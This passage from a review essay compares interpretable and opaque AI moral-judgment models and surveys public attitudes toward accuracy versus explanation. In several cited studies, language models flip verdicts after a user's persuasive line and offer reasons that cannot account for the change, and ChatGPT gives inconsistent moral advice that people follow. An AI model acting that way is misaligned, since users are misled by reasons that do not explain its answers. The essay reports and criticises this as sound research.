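These systems partly support the claim that an explainable model with weak predictions has limited practical use. A game that used MoralStrength to block immoral actions would let nearly three-quarters of them through, since the list detected a vice in only 24.8% of the actions in *Suspect*, while the students found one in 92.3%. A hospital that always followed METHAD would depart from the ethicists' answer in about a quarter of cases. If it forced treatment on a competent patient, being able to trace the error to a weight would not make the treatment less wrong.

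The interpretable models also cover a narrower range of dilemmas. GenEth needs new cases and a new rule for each kind of dilemma, and METHAD can advise only on whether to treat. Delphi accepts almost any short description, which makes it useful for other tasks. For example, Jiang and colleagues used it to choose between sentences for a computer-written story, and readers rated the stories as kinder and fairer. A model that needs a person to enter 20 answers could not be used to choose sentences in this way.

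One reply is that a weak model can be useful if people know where it is weak. A hospital could use METHAD only for refusals, withdrawal of treatment and consent in minors. These make up 36 of the 69 cases, and METHAD's average agreement on them was 85%. That figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from choosing the best categories after seeing the results. METHAD could also abstain when its recommendation is near 0.5, and Meier and colleagues suggest such borderline cases may need closer scrutiny. Anderson and Anderson would restrict coverage on principle because they think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree.

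But researchers can also measure an opaque model's accuracy for each type of case and have it abstain when its score is near the cut-off. The advantage of a readable model is that people can foresee failures that no test has yet revealed. An ethicist who sees that METHAD has no node for justice knows, without testing such a case, that a shortage of beds won't affect its output.

Expert checking is a stronger reply. Suppose a readable model is wrong in 25 cases out of 100 and an opaque one in 10. If reviewers catch 80% of the readable model's errors but only 40% of the opaque model's, 5 errors remain from the readable model and 6 from the opaque one. If they catch 60% of both models' errors, 10 remain from the readable model and 4 from the opaque one. (These catch rates are invented.) The case for the less accurate model therefore depends on how much its readability helps reviewers, and Meier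 and colleagues did not test whether clinicians could spot METHAD's mistakes. Checking also takes time, and an expert who has to enter 20 answers and then examine the result may decide faster without the program.

Meier and colleagues do not intend METHAD for unsupervised use. They suggest it could help train medical students or give families informal guidance, and Meier told Relias Media, in *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*, that the team was not trying to develop a product to replace human decisions. A wrong answer may even be useful for teaching if students can analyze how the model reached it. Experts can also correct this type of model directly. Zakaria (2026), in *A human-centric fuzzy decision support system for medical diagnosis*, proposes a fuzzy cognitive map in which experts adjust the connections as the model learns from data, although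 it is for diagnosis, not ethics.

### Hybrids of language models and readable rules

If reading the story is the main difficulty, a language model can read it and a rule can determine the verdict. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024) explore this design in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*. A language model extracts the morally relevant features from a description, and an interpretable model of human moral thinking uses them to predict people's judgments.

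Morlat and colleagues tested a hybrid of this kind, called COMETH. They wrote 300 short scenarios about euthanasia, killing to protect someone, two kinds of lying, stealing and illegal protest. Each of 101 people then judged 50 scenarios, saying whether they blamed the act, supported it or were neutral, so each scenario received about 17 answers.

COMETH first uses a language model to identify the act in each scenario, such as stealing. It then groups scenarios about the same act by how people judged them, so widely condemned thefts go in one group and widely supported thefts in another. Next, a language model lists short features the scenarios in a group share, such as "explicit consent only" in some euthanasia cases. Finally, COMETH learns a weight for each feature, uses the weights to find the group a scenario fits best, and predicts that group's most common judgment.

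COMETH matched the majority's judgment in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% for the same three language models when they answered on their own. It did better on euthanasia and killing to protect than on protest and stealing. The comparison favors COMETH, however, because it learned from the survey answers and the prompted models did not. One model's score also ranged from 41% to 64% depending on how the prompt was worded. To measure how much accuracy is lost by using readable weights, the researchers would have needed to train an opaque model on the same answers.

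The feature extraction step remains opaque. One scenario reads "A farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night." The language model assigned it several features, including "Armed attacker". Nothing in the sentence indicates that the stranger had a weapon, so either the language model added one or the label refers to the farmer. Only the first reading would help to excuse the shooting. COMETH correctly predicted that most people would support the farmer (10 of the 17 or so participants did), but its weights cannot show which reading produced the prediction. A person can still notice the problem by comparing the label with the sentence, which is impossible with Delphi's internal numbers.

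Jiang and colleagues built a different hybrid that keeps Delphi and adds rules to it, and their results come closer to a direct measure of the loss. Delphi-Hybrid collects Delphi's verdicts on the original description, on paraphrases of it and on its parts, along with verdicts from rules based on ten common moral principles, such as not killing. A program then checks these verdicts for contradictions, discards the ones that fit worst with the others and takes a majority vote among the rest. For example, Delphi's verdict on "mass genocide for greater good" was neutral. But its verdicts on the paraphrases and on "mass genocide" alone were negative, as was the verdict from the rule against killing, so the final verdict was negative.

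Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult questions from users of the public demonstration, but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary examples from the Norm Bank. That loss is small, but Delphi-Hybrid is only partly interpretable. A user can see which verdicts went into the vote and which ones the program threw out, and can change a rule that seems wrong. But five of the eleven verdicts in the genocide example came from Delphi, and the user cannot see why Delphi called mass genocide bad in one wording and neutral in another.

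## Why is an accurate but opaque moral model hard to trust?

At least four arguments could support Aijaz and colleagues' claim that an accurate but opaque model is hard to trust. The model may reach the right verdicts for the wrong reasons and then fail on new cases. Its accuracy may measure only how often its verdicts match people's judgments. The people it affects get no reasons they could dispute. And someone who accepts its verdict without understanding it may be doing something wrong even when the verdict is right. All four concern trustworthiness, meaning whether relying on the model is justified, rather than whether people are willing to rely on it.

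### Right for the wrong reasons

Researchers usually measure accuracy on cases that resemble the training cases. A model can do well on them by relying on a detail that often accompanies wrongdoing but doesn't make anything wrong. It will then fail on cases where only the detail or only the wrongdoing is present. If the model is opaque, nobody can read its rules to predict the failure.

Some of Delphi's mistakes look like this. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier and longer account of the project, reports that Delphi called killing a bear or a cute bear wrong but misjudged killing an ugly bear. It said practicing the drums was okay at 12:00 and 12:15 p.m. but rude at 12:30. It also said torturing a cat in secret was cruel, but torturing it "if others don't see it" was okay.

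Two experiments from 2026 measure how much irrelevant details can change language models' moral judgments. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) drew on psychology, where some experiments suggest that people are more helpful when they smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images that were morally irrelevant. A third were pleasant (a picnic), a third neutral (getting ready for work) and a third unpleasant (a bad smell). They put each text in front of moral dilemmas from three existing collections and measured how much it changed the probability that a model gave to each answer. The models were GPT-4.1 and three small open models with 3 or 4 billion parameters.

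On one collection's 687 easy choices, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant texts made the small Llama model 30 percentage points less likely, on average, to choose the right action. Most of this drop had little to do with unpleasantness, because no model's results for unpleasant and neutral texts differed by more than 9 points. Adding almost any text seems to have made Llama's choices worse. Mood mattered more when the models judged 500 everyday situations from Delphi's Norm Bank. Unpleasant texts raised the probability that the small Gemma model answered "wrong" by 48 points compared with no added text, and by 53 points compared with neutral text.

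Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made Gemma and Llama more sensitive to it. The written reasoning of another model, Qwen, suggests one cause. After a text about a messy roommate, Qwen's reasoning included the possibility that the user was in a bad mood and might act differently, which is a prediction of what someone would do rather than an answer to the question of what they should do.

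A 20-point shift can leave the model's preferred answer unchanged, as a fall from 95% to 75% does. GPT-4.1 also shifted less than the small models, and Shaw and colleagues tested none of the leading models of 2026.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, counted changed verdicts instead, and used larger models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another language model rewrote each post in 11 ways that kept the conflict the same. The four models then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, giving 129,156 judgments of the rewritten posts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested different ways of asking the question on a smaller sample.

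| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the model judged the same post three times) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail, such as the weather | 7.5% |
| An added line of persuasion, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| The point of view and style of the narration | 24.3% |
| The model had to explain before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| The same instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
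| The model gave free-form advice instead of choosing a label | 55.0% |

Trivial edits had no more effect than asking again. The effect of point of view is harder to interpret, since a reader might reasonably be more suspicious of people who describe their own quarrels. But the position of the instructions can't matter morally, and moving them changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts. GPT-4.1 was also the most consistent model when it judged the same post repeatedly, with identical verdicts 96% of the time. So a model can look very stable until someone changes the right thing. (The 55% is a rough figure, because another model had to infer a verdict from the advice, and two people who did the same task agreed only 66% of the time.)

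The best reply is that researchers discovered all of this without looking inside the models. If testing can reveal wrong reasons, more testing may be a good substitute for readability. If a tester tries 300 randomly chosen details and none changes the verdict, the failure rate for details of that kind is probably below 1%. Many of the verdict changes also occurred in cases where people would disagree. Rewriting a post changed the verdict 54% of the time when the original verdict blamed no one, but only 9% of the time when it blamed the other party.

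But someone testing an opaque model first has to think of the right kind of detail to test. With a choice model, people can see without a test that a detail cannot affect the result, just as they can see that METHAD has no node for justice. That protection is weaker in hybrids such as COMETH, where a language model fills in the features. A readable model can also use bad reasons, but people can see them.

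### What would count as a track record?

More testing helps only if the testers can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In medicine they often can, and some philosophers think a proven track record is then enough. Alex John London makes this case in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and plausible theories about how treatments work have often turned out to be false. London argues that patients need good evidence that a tool does more good than harm in its intended use. A careful trial can provide this evidence for an opaque model, so insisting on an explanation could hurt patients if it means using a less accurate model.

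Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma develop a similar view, computational reliabilism, in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They argue that people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if it reliably gives correct ones. Evidence of reliability can come from technical checks, robustness tests, expert knowledge and the algorithm's past successes and failures, and none of it requires following the computation. However, they think a doctor still has to consider whether acting on a reliable result is desirable.

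The argument assumes that we can find out whether the model is reliable. If a model reports a tumor on a scan, a biopsy can show whether it was right. But if a model recommends giving a kidney to the younger of two patients, nothing that happens later will show whether that was the right choice. If the transplant fails, that would only show that a medical prediction was wrong.

In practice, researchers compare the model's verdicts with other people's opinions. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models, and found that the evaluations mainly tested whether models could match human judgments. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object that morality isn't like guessing the weight of an ox. In a famous contest, the average guess was very close to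 the ox's actual weight, which could be checked by weighing it. Moral opinions can't be checked that way, and a majority can be badly wrong. Their example is prejudice against Roma people, which most people hold in some parts of Europe. Suppose 70% of a town approves of refusing to rent homes to Roma families. Measured against the town's opinions, a model that approves would be 70% accurate and one that condemns the practice would be 30% accurate.

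A model's record of accuracy can also come from questions that have little to do with morality. Talat and colleagues point out that Delphi labeled drinking soy milk as bad if you are allergic to soy, which is reasonable health advice but hardly an ethical judgment. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included a wide range of social norms, citing work in moral psychology that finds no coherent line between moral rules and conventions. Even if no such line exists, accuracy on health advice and phone etiquette is weak evidence that a model can judge who should get a kidney.

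The reliability argument does work when the model is meant to predict what people think, because their opinions are then the outcome. A hospital that has already decided to break ties according to public opinion can check a model against a new survey without knowing whether the public is right.

Partial checks are also available for models that issue verdicts of their own. Researchers can test them on cases that almost everyone finds clear. They can also check for consistency, which sets a minimum error rate even when nobody knows the right answers. If a model gives different verdicts on two versions of a story that are morally the same, at least one verdict is wrong. So if $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the error rates on the two versions and $d$ is the share of stories on which the verdicts differ,

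$$\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} \ge \frac{d}{2}$$

For the point-of-view changes, $d$ was 24.3%. If point of view is morally irrelevant, the models were wrong at least 12% of the time on average. The true error rate could be much higher, because a model can be wrong without changing its answer.

Neither check provides much evidence about contested cases, where people are most likely to want advice. An interpretable model has no better track record there, but people can evaluate its rule directly. The German commission on autonomous vehicles could reject the use of victims' ages without waiting to see how crashes turned out. Anyone who can read a model's weights can check whether it uses age. With an opaque model, people have to infer the rule from its verdicts, which again requires testing.

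### Is Delphi an opinion survey?

Delphi's developers say that it describes moral opinion and doesn't tell anyone what to do. If so, they can answer much of the worry about track records, since a description of opinion only has to match opinion. Talat and colleagues reject this defense. They argue that a moral judgment states how things ought to be, so a program that produces such judgments "cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms". They add that including conflicting opinions improves a description of what people believe, but a guide to action that included them all would contradict itself.

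*A Word on Machine Ethics* first made this criticism in 2021, and Jiang and colleagues replied in a revised version of their own paper. They write that the World Values Survey has asked thousands of people for their moral views since 1981 and published the most common answers by country. The social scientists who run it don't endorse those answers, and publishing them need not change anyone's mind. In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues again decline to endorse the judgments in the Norm Bank and write that Delphi is not ready to be an "authoritative guide" for everyday ethical decisions.

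The reply shows that people can report moral opinions without endorsing them, but Delphi's answers are a poor example of such reports. A survey reports who answered and how many people chose each option. Delphi outputs only "it's rude", so a user can't tell whether 95% of people would agree or 55%, or who those people are. Its answer would be much more like a survey report if it were "about 80% of our American crowdworkers would call this rude".

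Delphi's developers also use it for more than description. They used its judgments to choose sentences for computer-written stories. When they tested it on human rights, they counted every disagreement with the United Nations declaration as an error, whatever the crowdworkers might have thought. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is prescriptive. It is sensible, but it implies that matching crowdworkers' judgments is not enough.

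### Reasons that people can dispute

Suppose a kidney program passes over a patient because a model ranked someone else higher. If the program uses a choice model, it can tell her that she ranked lower because she has one dependent and drinks more than the other patient. She could then correct a fact, by saying that she has two dependents, or challenge the rule, by arguing that drinking shouldn't count. If the program uses a neural network, it can tell her the score but not which facts or rules to challenge.

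The argument is that people are entitled to contest decisions that seriously affect them, but can't do so effectively without knowing the reasons, which an opaque model doesn't provide. High accuracy doesn't answer this argument, because even if the network's ranking is correct, the patient has had no chance to make her case.

Talat and colleagues apply this to society as a whole, arguing that moral views improve through disagreement, as views on slavery and the treatment of gay people did, and that people can debate a norm only if they know what it is. The crowdworkers who supplied Delphi's training data could defend their own judgments, but they don't control or even know about the new ones Delphi produces from them, so nobody is clearly accountable for its verdicts. European data protection law gives people a right to challenge some automated decisions, but that right is hard to use when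 the moral prediction is buried inside a larger system.

Talat and colleagues conclude that such models are "unsafe at any accuracy". They would prefer technology that, like a seat belt, is safe without making moral judgments and leaves moral decisions to people. Interpretability alone would not satisfy them, since they also criticize the Moral Machine, even though a short list of weights predicts its visitors' choices very well. Publishing the weights would let people object to them, but someone would also have to be obliged to consider those objections.

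John Zerilli and colleagues offer the best-known reply in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making: Is There a Double Standard?* (2019). Human judges are opaque too, because nobody can inspect the process in a judge's brain that leads to a verdict, and judges may be mistaken about why they decided as they did. Yet we accept their explanations in terms of reasons, beliefs and aims. Zerilli and colleagues argue that it would be unfair to ask more of algorithms, especially if that means we keep using people who decide less well.

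This argument answers anyone who demands a full account of a model's inner workings. Evidence about human judgment also supports it, since some of the people interviewed about kidney patients changed their opinions as they talked. It is a weaker answer to the demand for reasons that people can contest, because a judge's written reasons are useful even if they don't accurately describe how the judge reached the decision. A higher court can overturn the decision if the reasons don't support it. Lawyers can cite the reasons in the next case, and the judge will have to apply them again or explain how that case differs.

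A language model can also give reasons, but they may not constrain its verdicts. In one post that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea because caffeine tends to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one. The researchers then replaced his closing question, about whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four models blamed him. Their explanations described him as paternalistic, judgmental or disrespectful of her autonomy. His behavior was the same in both versions, so these reasons can't account for the change in verdict.

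A judge who decided two identical cases differently would face the same criticism, and an appeal court could correct the inconsistency. So the double-standard objection shows that an opaque model could meet the standard we set for judges if its verdicts followed from its stated reasons across cases and some person or institution had to answer for them. These conditions are demanding, but they don't require anyone to read the model's parameters. There is also a reason to be stricter with models, which is that judges make different mistakes and can correct one another, while a single model used in every hospital would repeat the same mistake in all of them.

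### Taking a machine's word for it

Another argument concerns the person who accepts the verdict rather than the people whom the decision affects. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realizes that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which for Hills includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to work out the answer in similar cases.

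Hills gives two main reasons why this matters. First, people should be able to justify their actions to others, but Eleanor can only say that her friend told her. Second, an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. If Eleanor gives up meat on her friend's word, she does the right thing, but not for those reasons.

Sarah McGrath, in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009), observes that deferring to someone else on a purely moral question seems strange, though few people mind relying on an expert for facts about a medicine. If someone knows all the relevant facts about meat but believes that eating it is wrong only because another person said so, something seems to be missing. This is puzzling if there are moral facts that some people know better than others, because deferring to those people should then be as sensible as deferring to a doctor.

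An opaque model puts its users in Eleanor's position, or a worse one, because she could at least ask her friend to explain. An interpretable model offers more, but it may not offer moral understanding either. A doctor who sees a weight of 0.5 for each child can learn how the model reached its verdict, but not why children should count. GenEth comes closer, because its rules refer to duties such as preventing harm, which a person could cite as reasons.

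*A Defense of Moral Deference* (Enoch, 2014) rejects this argument. David Enoch imagines that he tends to support his country's wars when they begin and regret it later, while a friend tends to see from the start which wars are unjust. When the next war comes, he should trust the friend's judgment over his own. It would be self-indulgent to accept a greater risk of wronging other people just to form his own opinion. Similarly, if a doctor is right in 70% of difficult cases and an adviser in 90%, a doctor who insists on deciding alone will wrong 20 more patients in every 100 such cases, and those patients have little reason to care about the doctor's moral understanding.

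Enoch's reply is convincing if the adviser is more reliable. The doctor can also follow the advice today and try to understand it later. But the argument needs evidence that the adviser is right 90% of the time, and for an opaque moral model the only evidence may be that other people agree with it. Enoch's example suggests one way to get better evidence, because he measures the friend against his own later, more considered judgments. A hospital could similarly record a model's advice and ask its ethics committee, months later, which decisions the committee still endorses. This would take years and the results would reflect the committee's blind spots, but they would be better evidence than agreement with first impressions.

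The argument is also limited to cases where someone accepts a model's judgment about what is right. It doesn't apply when a psychologist uses a model to predict survey answers, because nobody is deferring to the model on moral questions.

### How much interpretability is enough?

If the need for interpretability varies with the use, a single standard for every system makes little sense. *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* (Vijayaraghavan and Badea, 2023) proposes a standard that depends on the kind of system. It ranks the options roughly from easiest to hardest to build. The lowest level is an opaque model with no explanation, followed by an opaque model with post hoc explanations. The next is "algorithmic transparency", a formal understanding of how the model learns. The highest is "decomposability", which for moral decisions means an intuitive, step-by-step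 explanation of each major decision.

| Kind of system | Minimum that Vijayaraghavan and Badea recommend |
|---|---|
| Opaque, with a narrow and well-defined task | Explanations or sequences of decisions that are consistent across important groups of people |
| Single-purpose | Guarantees about behavior, such as logical rules or limits on the probability of an error |
| General-purpose | The same guarantees, plus explanations of the steps in each task |
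| Used by several kinds of people | Explanations suited to each, in both technical and ordinary language |

Their general rule is that more capable systems with more users need more interpretability. A program that sorts the news by mood for one person may not need to be transparent. If a company sells it to millions of people, it needs to be more transparent, because it could help create echo chambers and divide the public. They also advise against models that learn morality only from examples, as Delphi does, and prefer those that start with some moral principles. METHAD, which has one purpose and three built-in principles, is much closer to what they recommend.

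Vijayaraghavan and Badea describe these as general safety rules based on limited evidence, and they don't test whether the levels prevent mistakes. They treat interpretability mainly as a tool for finding and correcting errors, so their proposal best addresses the worry that a model is right for the wrong reasons. They set aside the question of who is responsible for a decision, which is central to the patient's complaint. Their rule also depends heavily on scale. A program that ranks kidney patients at a single hospital has few users and a narrow task, but a patient who loses a place because of it has as strong a claim to an explanation as she would if every hospital used it.

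## Do people prefer accuracy or an explanation when they cannot have both?

People generally say they want AI decisions to come with an explanation, but many will give up the explanation for greater accuracy, especially in medicine. Their preference is much less clear for programs that make moral judgments, because researchers have rarely offered them that choice.

Surveys and experiments of this kind measure how much people trust a model, but people may trust an unreliable model or distrust a reliable one. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and could then switch to it. When written explanations accompanied the suggestions, participants with no experience of AI switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The explanations persuaded these participants but hardly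 helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones.

### Wanting explanations and paying for them

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK. In the first, 170 Americans rated how important it was that an AI be explainable "even if it performs accurately", on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4 across a wide range of uses, but 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organizing pictures. Ratings did not clearly differ between AIs that decided by themselves and AIs that only advised a person.

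The researchers then varied the stakes and the scarcity of resources in five situations: allocating vaccines, sending first responders after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and choosing standby passengers for a flight. In the vaccine situation, for example, the flu could be mild or deadly, and vaccines could be plentiful or very limited. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high and when resources were scarce. In another study, participants rated the importance of explanations for models with accuracies from 60% to 90%. The ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average never dropped below 3.7.

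In all of these studies, participants could favor explanations without giving up accuracy. To introduce a trade-off, Nussberger and colleagues told participants that more accurate AI is often less explainable and asked them to position a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. In both studies that used the slider, the average answer favored accuracy, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation. High stakes and scarcity had made explanations seem more important when there was no trade-off, but here they shifted answers toward accuracy.

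The table gives the size of these effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

| What participants did | People | Effect of high stakes | Effect of scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the importance of an explanation | 84 | 0.33 toward explanation | 0.19 toward explanation |
| Used the slider for every version of each situation | 112 | 0.12 toward accuracy | 0.09 toward accuracy |
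| Used the slider for one version of each situation | 1,344 | 0.06 toward accuracy | 0.03 toward accuracy |

The effects on the slider are tiny, particularly in the large study, where people could not compare versions. The overall preference for accuracy is clearer, but the question's wording may have encouraged it. Participants read that a more accurate AI makes "fewer mistakes", which Nussberger and colleagues warn might have inflated the value people put on accuracy. The alternative was also unappealing, because almost nobody would want an AI that is "not at all accurate", however well they understood it.

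The slider also has no numbers between its ends, so it doesn't measure how many points of accuracy people would trade for an explanation. Someone who leans toward accuracy on the slider might still give up the 1.1 points that separated the best choice model from the neural network on driverless-car dilemmas.

### Two citizens' juries

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries in which members of the public faced a more concrete choice. One jury met in Manchester and the other in Coventry. Each had 18 people, selected by the organizers to resemble the population of England, and lasted five days. The jurors questioned expert witnesses, discussed four scenarios, and voted anonymously for one of three systems in each scenario.

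System A was an expert system whose reasoning people could trace from start to finish. System B was a random forest, and people could know which factors affected its output but not how. System C was a deep learning model that gave no explanation.

| Scenario | A: full explanation, less accurate than human experts | B: partial explanation, as accurate as experts | C: no explanation, more accurate than experts |
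|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplantation | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two healthcare scenarios, jurors thought that accuracy would save lives and prevent wasted organs. Some pointed out that stroke patients don't usually ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. Another compared a kidney recipient to a lottery winner, who needs to know only that they have won. (The comparison works less well for a patient who loses out and wants to know why.)

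Jurors put little weight on accuracy in recruitment because they didn't think there was necessarily one best person for the job. They also wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. In the criminal justice scenario, they hoped explanations would help offenders change and let people find and correct bias in the data. One juror doubted that AI could detect something as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend.

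The contrast between healthcare and the other scenarios is large, but the kinds of witnesses also differed. The healthcare witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. The witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who would use the systems, such as recruitment agency staff, rather than the applicants or suspects being assessed. The recruitment result also differed between juries. Manchester's votes split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose B.

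The organizers chose the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, not to match real systems. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones, in which case there is no trade-off.

### Decisions with a moral side

Bail is closer to the concerns of computational ethics, because a judge must weigh the safety of the public against the rights of the defendant. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two experiments with about 200 Americans each. Participants read about real defendants in Florida and the bail decisions that a human or an AI program had recommended or made. They then rated their agreement with statements about eight kinds of responsibility, for example that the program had the authority to prevent further offenses or that it should be blamed.

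Participants agreed most with the statement that the adviser or decision-maker should justify its advice or decision. They expected this equally of AI and human decision-makers, even though they thought the AI had less authority and skill. They expected slightly more justification from human advisers than from AI advisers, by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale.

Lima and colleagues infer that the public may react badly to opaque AI in decisions such as bail. They may be right, but they did not vary how interpretable the AI was, and their participants gave up nothing by asking for a justification. The slider studies suggest that people can rate explanations as very important and still choose accuracy when they have to give up one for the other.

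In *Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot*, Momen, De Visser and colleagues (2023) had people ask Delphi for moral judgments, either through a humanlike robot or on a website. Participants rated both versions highly for moral competence and trustworthiness but found Delphi lacking because it couldn't justify its judgments. They also had little intention of relying on such a system in future. This fits the claim that an opaque moral model is hard to trust, but the study didn't include a version of Delphi that gave reasons, so we can't tell how much reasons would have helped.

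Some people object to the adviser itself, and neither better accuracy nor a clearer explanation would answer that objection. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military decisions, participants often doubted a robot's moral authority even when they agreed with its recommendation. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

### When the adviser gives reasons

Language models, unlike Delphi, readily give reasons for their verdicts. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study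 finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas without being told that some of it came from an AI.

The ratings measure how good the advice seemed to readers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with caution because the column's questions are so difficult. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o used more moral and more positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its lead.

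GPT-4o did much less well when researchers tested its predictive power. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared predictions from two OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, with the average ratings 940 people gave 60 situations. The predictions correlated strongly with the ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. A model can therefore impress people as a moral adviser while predicting poorly how strongly they approve or disapprove of an act.

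Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested whether people still like the advice when they know where it came from. They gave dilemmas from the same column to 642 people in three groups. The first group saw no advice and preferred an AI adviser to a human expert in 27.4% of cases. The second read advice labeled as GPT-4's or Appiah's and preferred GPT-4's in 46.8% of cases. The third read the same advice without labels and preferred GPT-4's in 53.7%.

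Part of the jump from 27.4% to 46.8% may come from a change in the question. The first group said which adviser they would want, while the second said which advice was more useful. The comparison between labeled and unlabeled advice doesn't have this problem, and it suggests that knowing the source lowered GPT-4's share by about 7 points. But both advisers always gave reasons, so the study by Meincke and colleagues doesn't show whether people would have liked the same verdicts without reasons.

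### Changing only the explanation

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether giving reasons for moral advice changes its effect on people's judgments. They asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants first read advice for or against pushing, with or without a supporting argument. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

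| Advice from ChatGPT | Thought pushing was right, after advice with an argument | Thought pushing was right, after advice without one |
|---|---|---|
| Push the stranger | 70% | 77% |
| Don't push the stranger | 27% | 23% |

The advice had a large effect, but the argument had no statistically significant one. The results were similar when participants thought the advice came from a moral adviser. Participants who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its plausibility 4.3 out of 6 on average when it came with an argument and 3.5 when it didn't. So an argument may make advice seem more plausible without persuading more people to follow it. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people facing a hard dilemma welcome any advice that relieves them of the decision.

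*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on how the researchers worded the question. People followed the advice in both directions, although ChatGPT had no consistent view. The answers date from December 2022, and later versions responded differently, but the result is still a clear case of people trusting advice that was not trustworthy.

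A November 2026 experiment separated an adviser's decision from its reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For someone who puts family first, the replies would be:

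- keep the family time, because being present is how you care for your children (decision and reasons both fit the person's values)
- keep the family time, because it leaves you free for a bigger offer later (only the decision fits)
- take the promotion, because the money is how you will care for your children (only the reasons fit)

When participants chose which adviser to ask, they picked the one that agreed with their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time. This was about 10 percentage points more often than the adviser that agreed only with their decision and 8 points more often than the adviser that agreed with both. Perhaps people who want advice like to hear a case for the other option based on reasons they accept.

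The preference weakened when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks, and no adviser was a consistent favorite. The share who didn't want to use any of the three rose from 12% when the task was to consult an adviser to 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf.

Park and colleagues show that people care about an adviser's reasons as well as its decisions. However, all three advisers gave reasons, and none was more accurate than the others. The experiment measured how well advice fitted a person's values and did not test whether people would accept more errors in return for a model they could understand.

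### From stroke diagnosis to moral verdicts

The findings about medicine probably don't carry over directly to models of moral opinion, where greater accuracy means agreeing with more survey answers. That is a much weaker reason to give up an explanation than the lives saved by more accurate stroke diagnosis.

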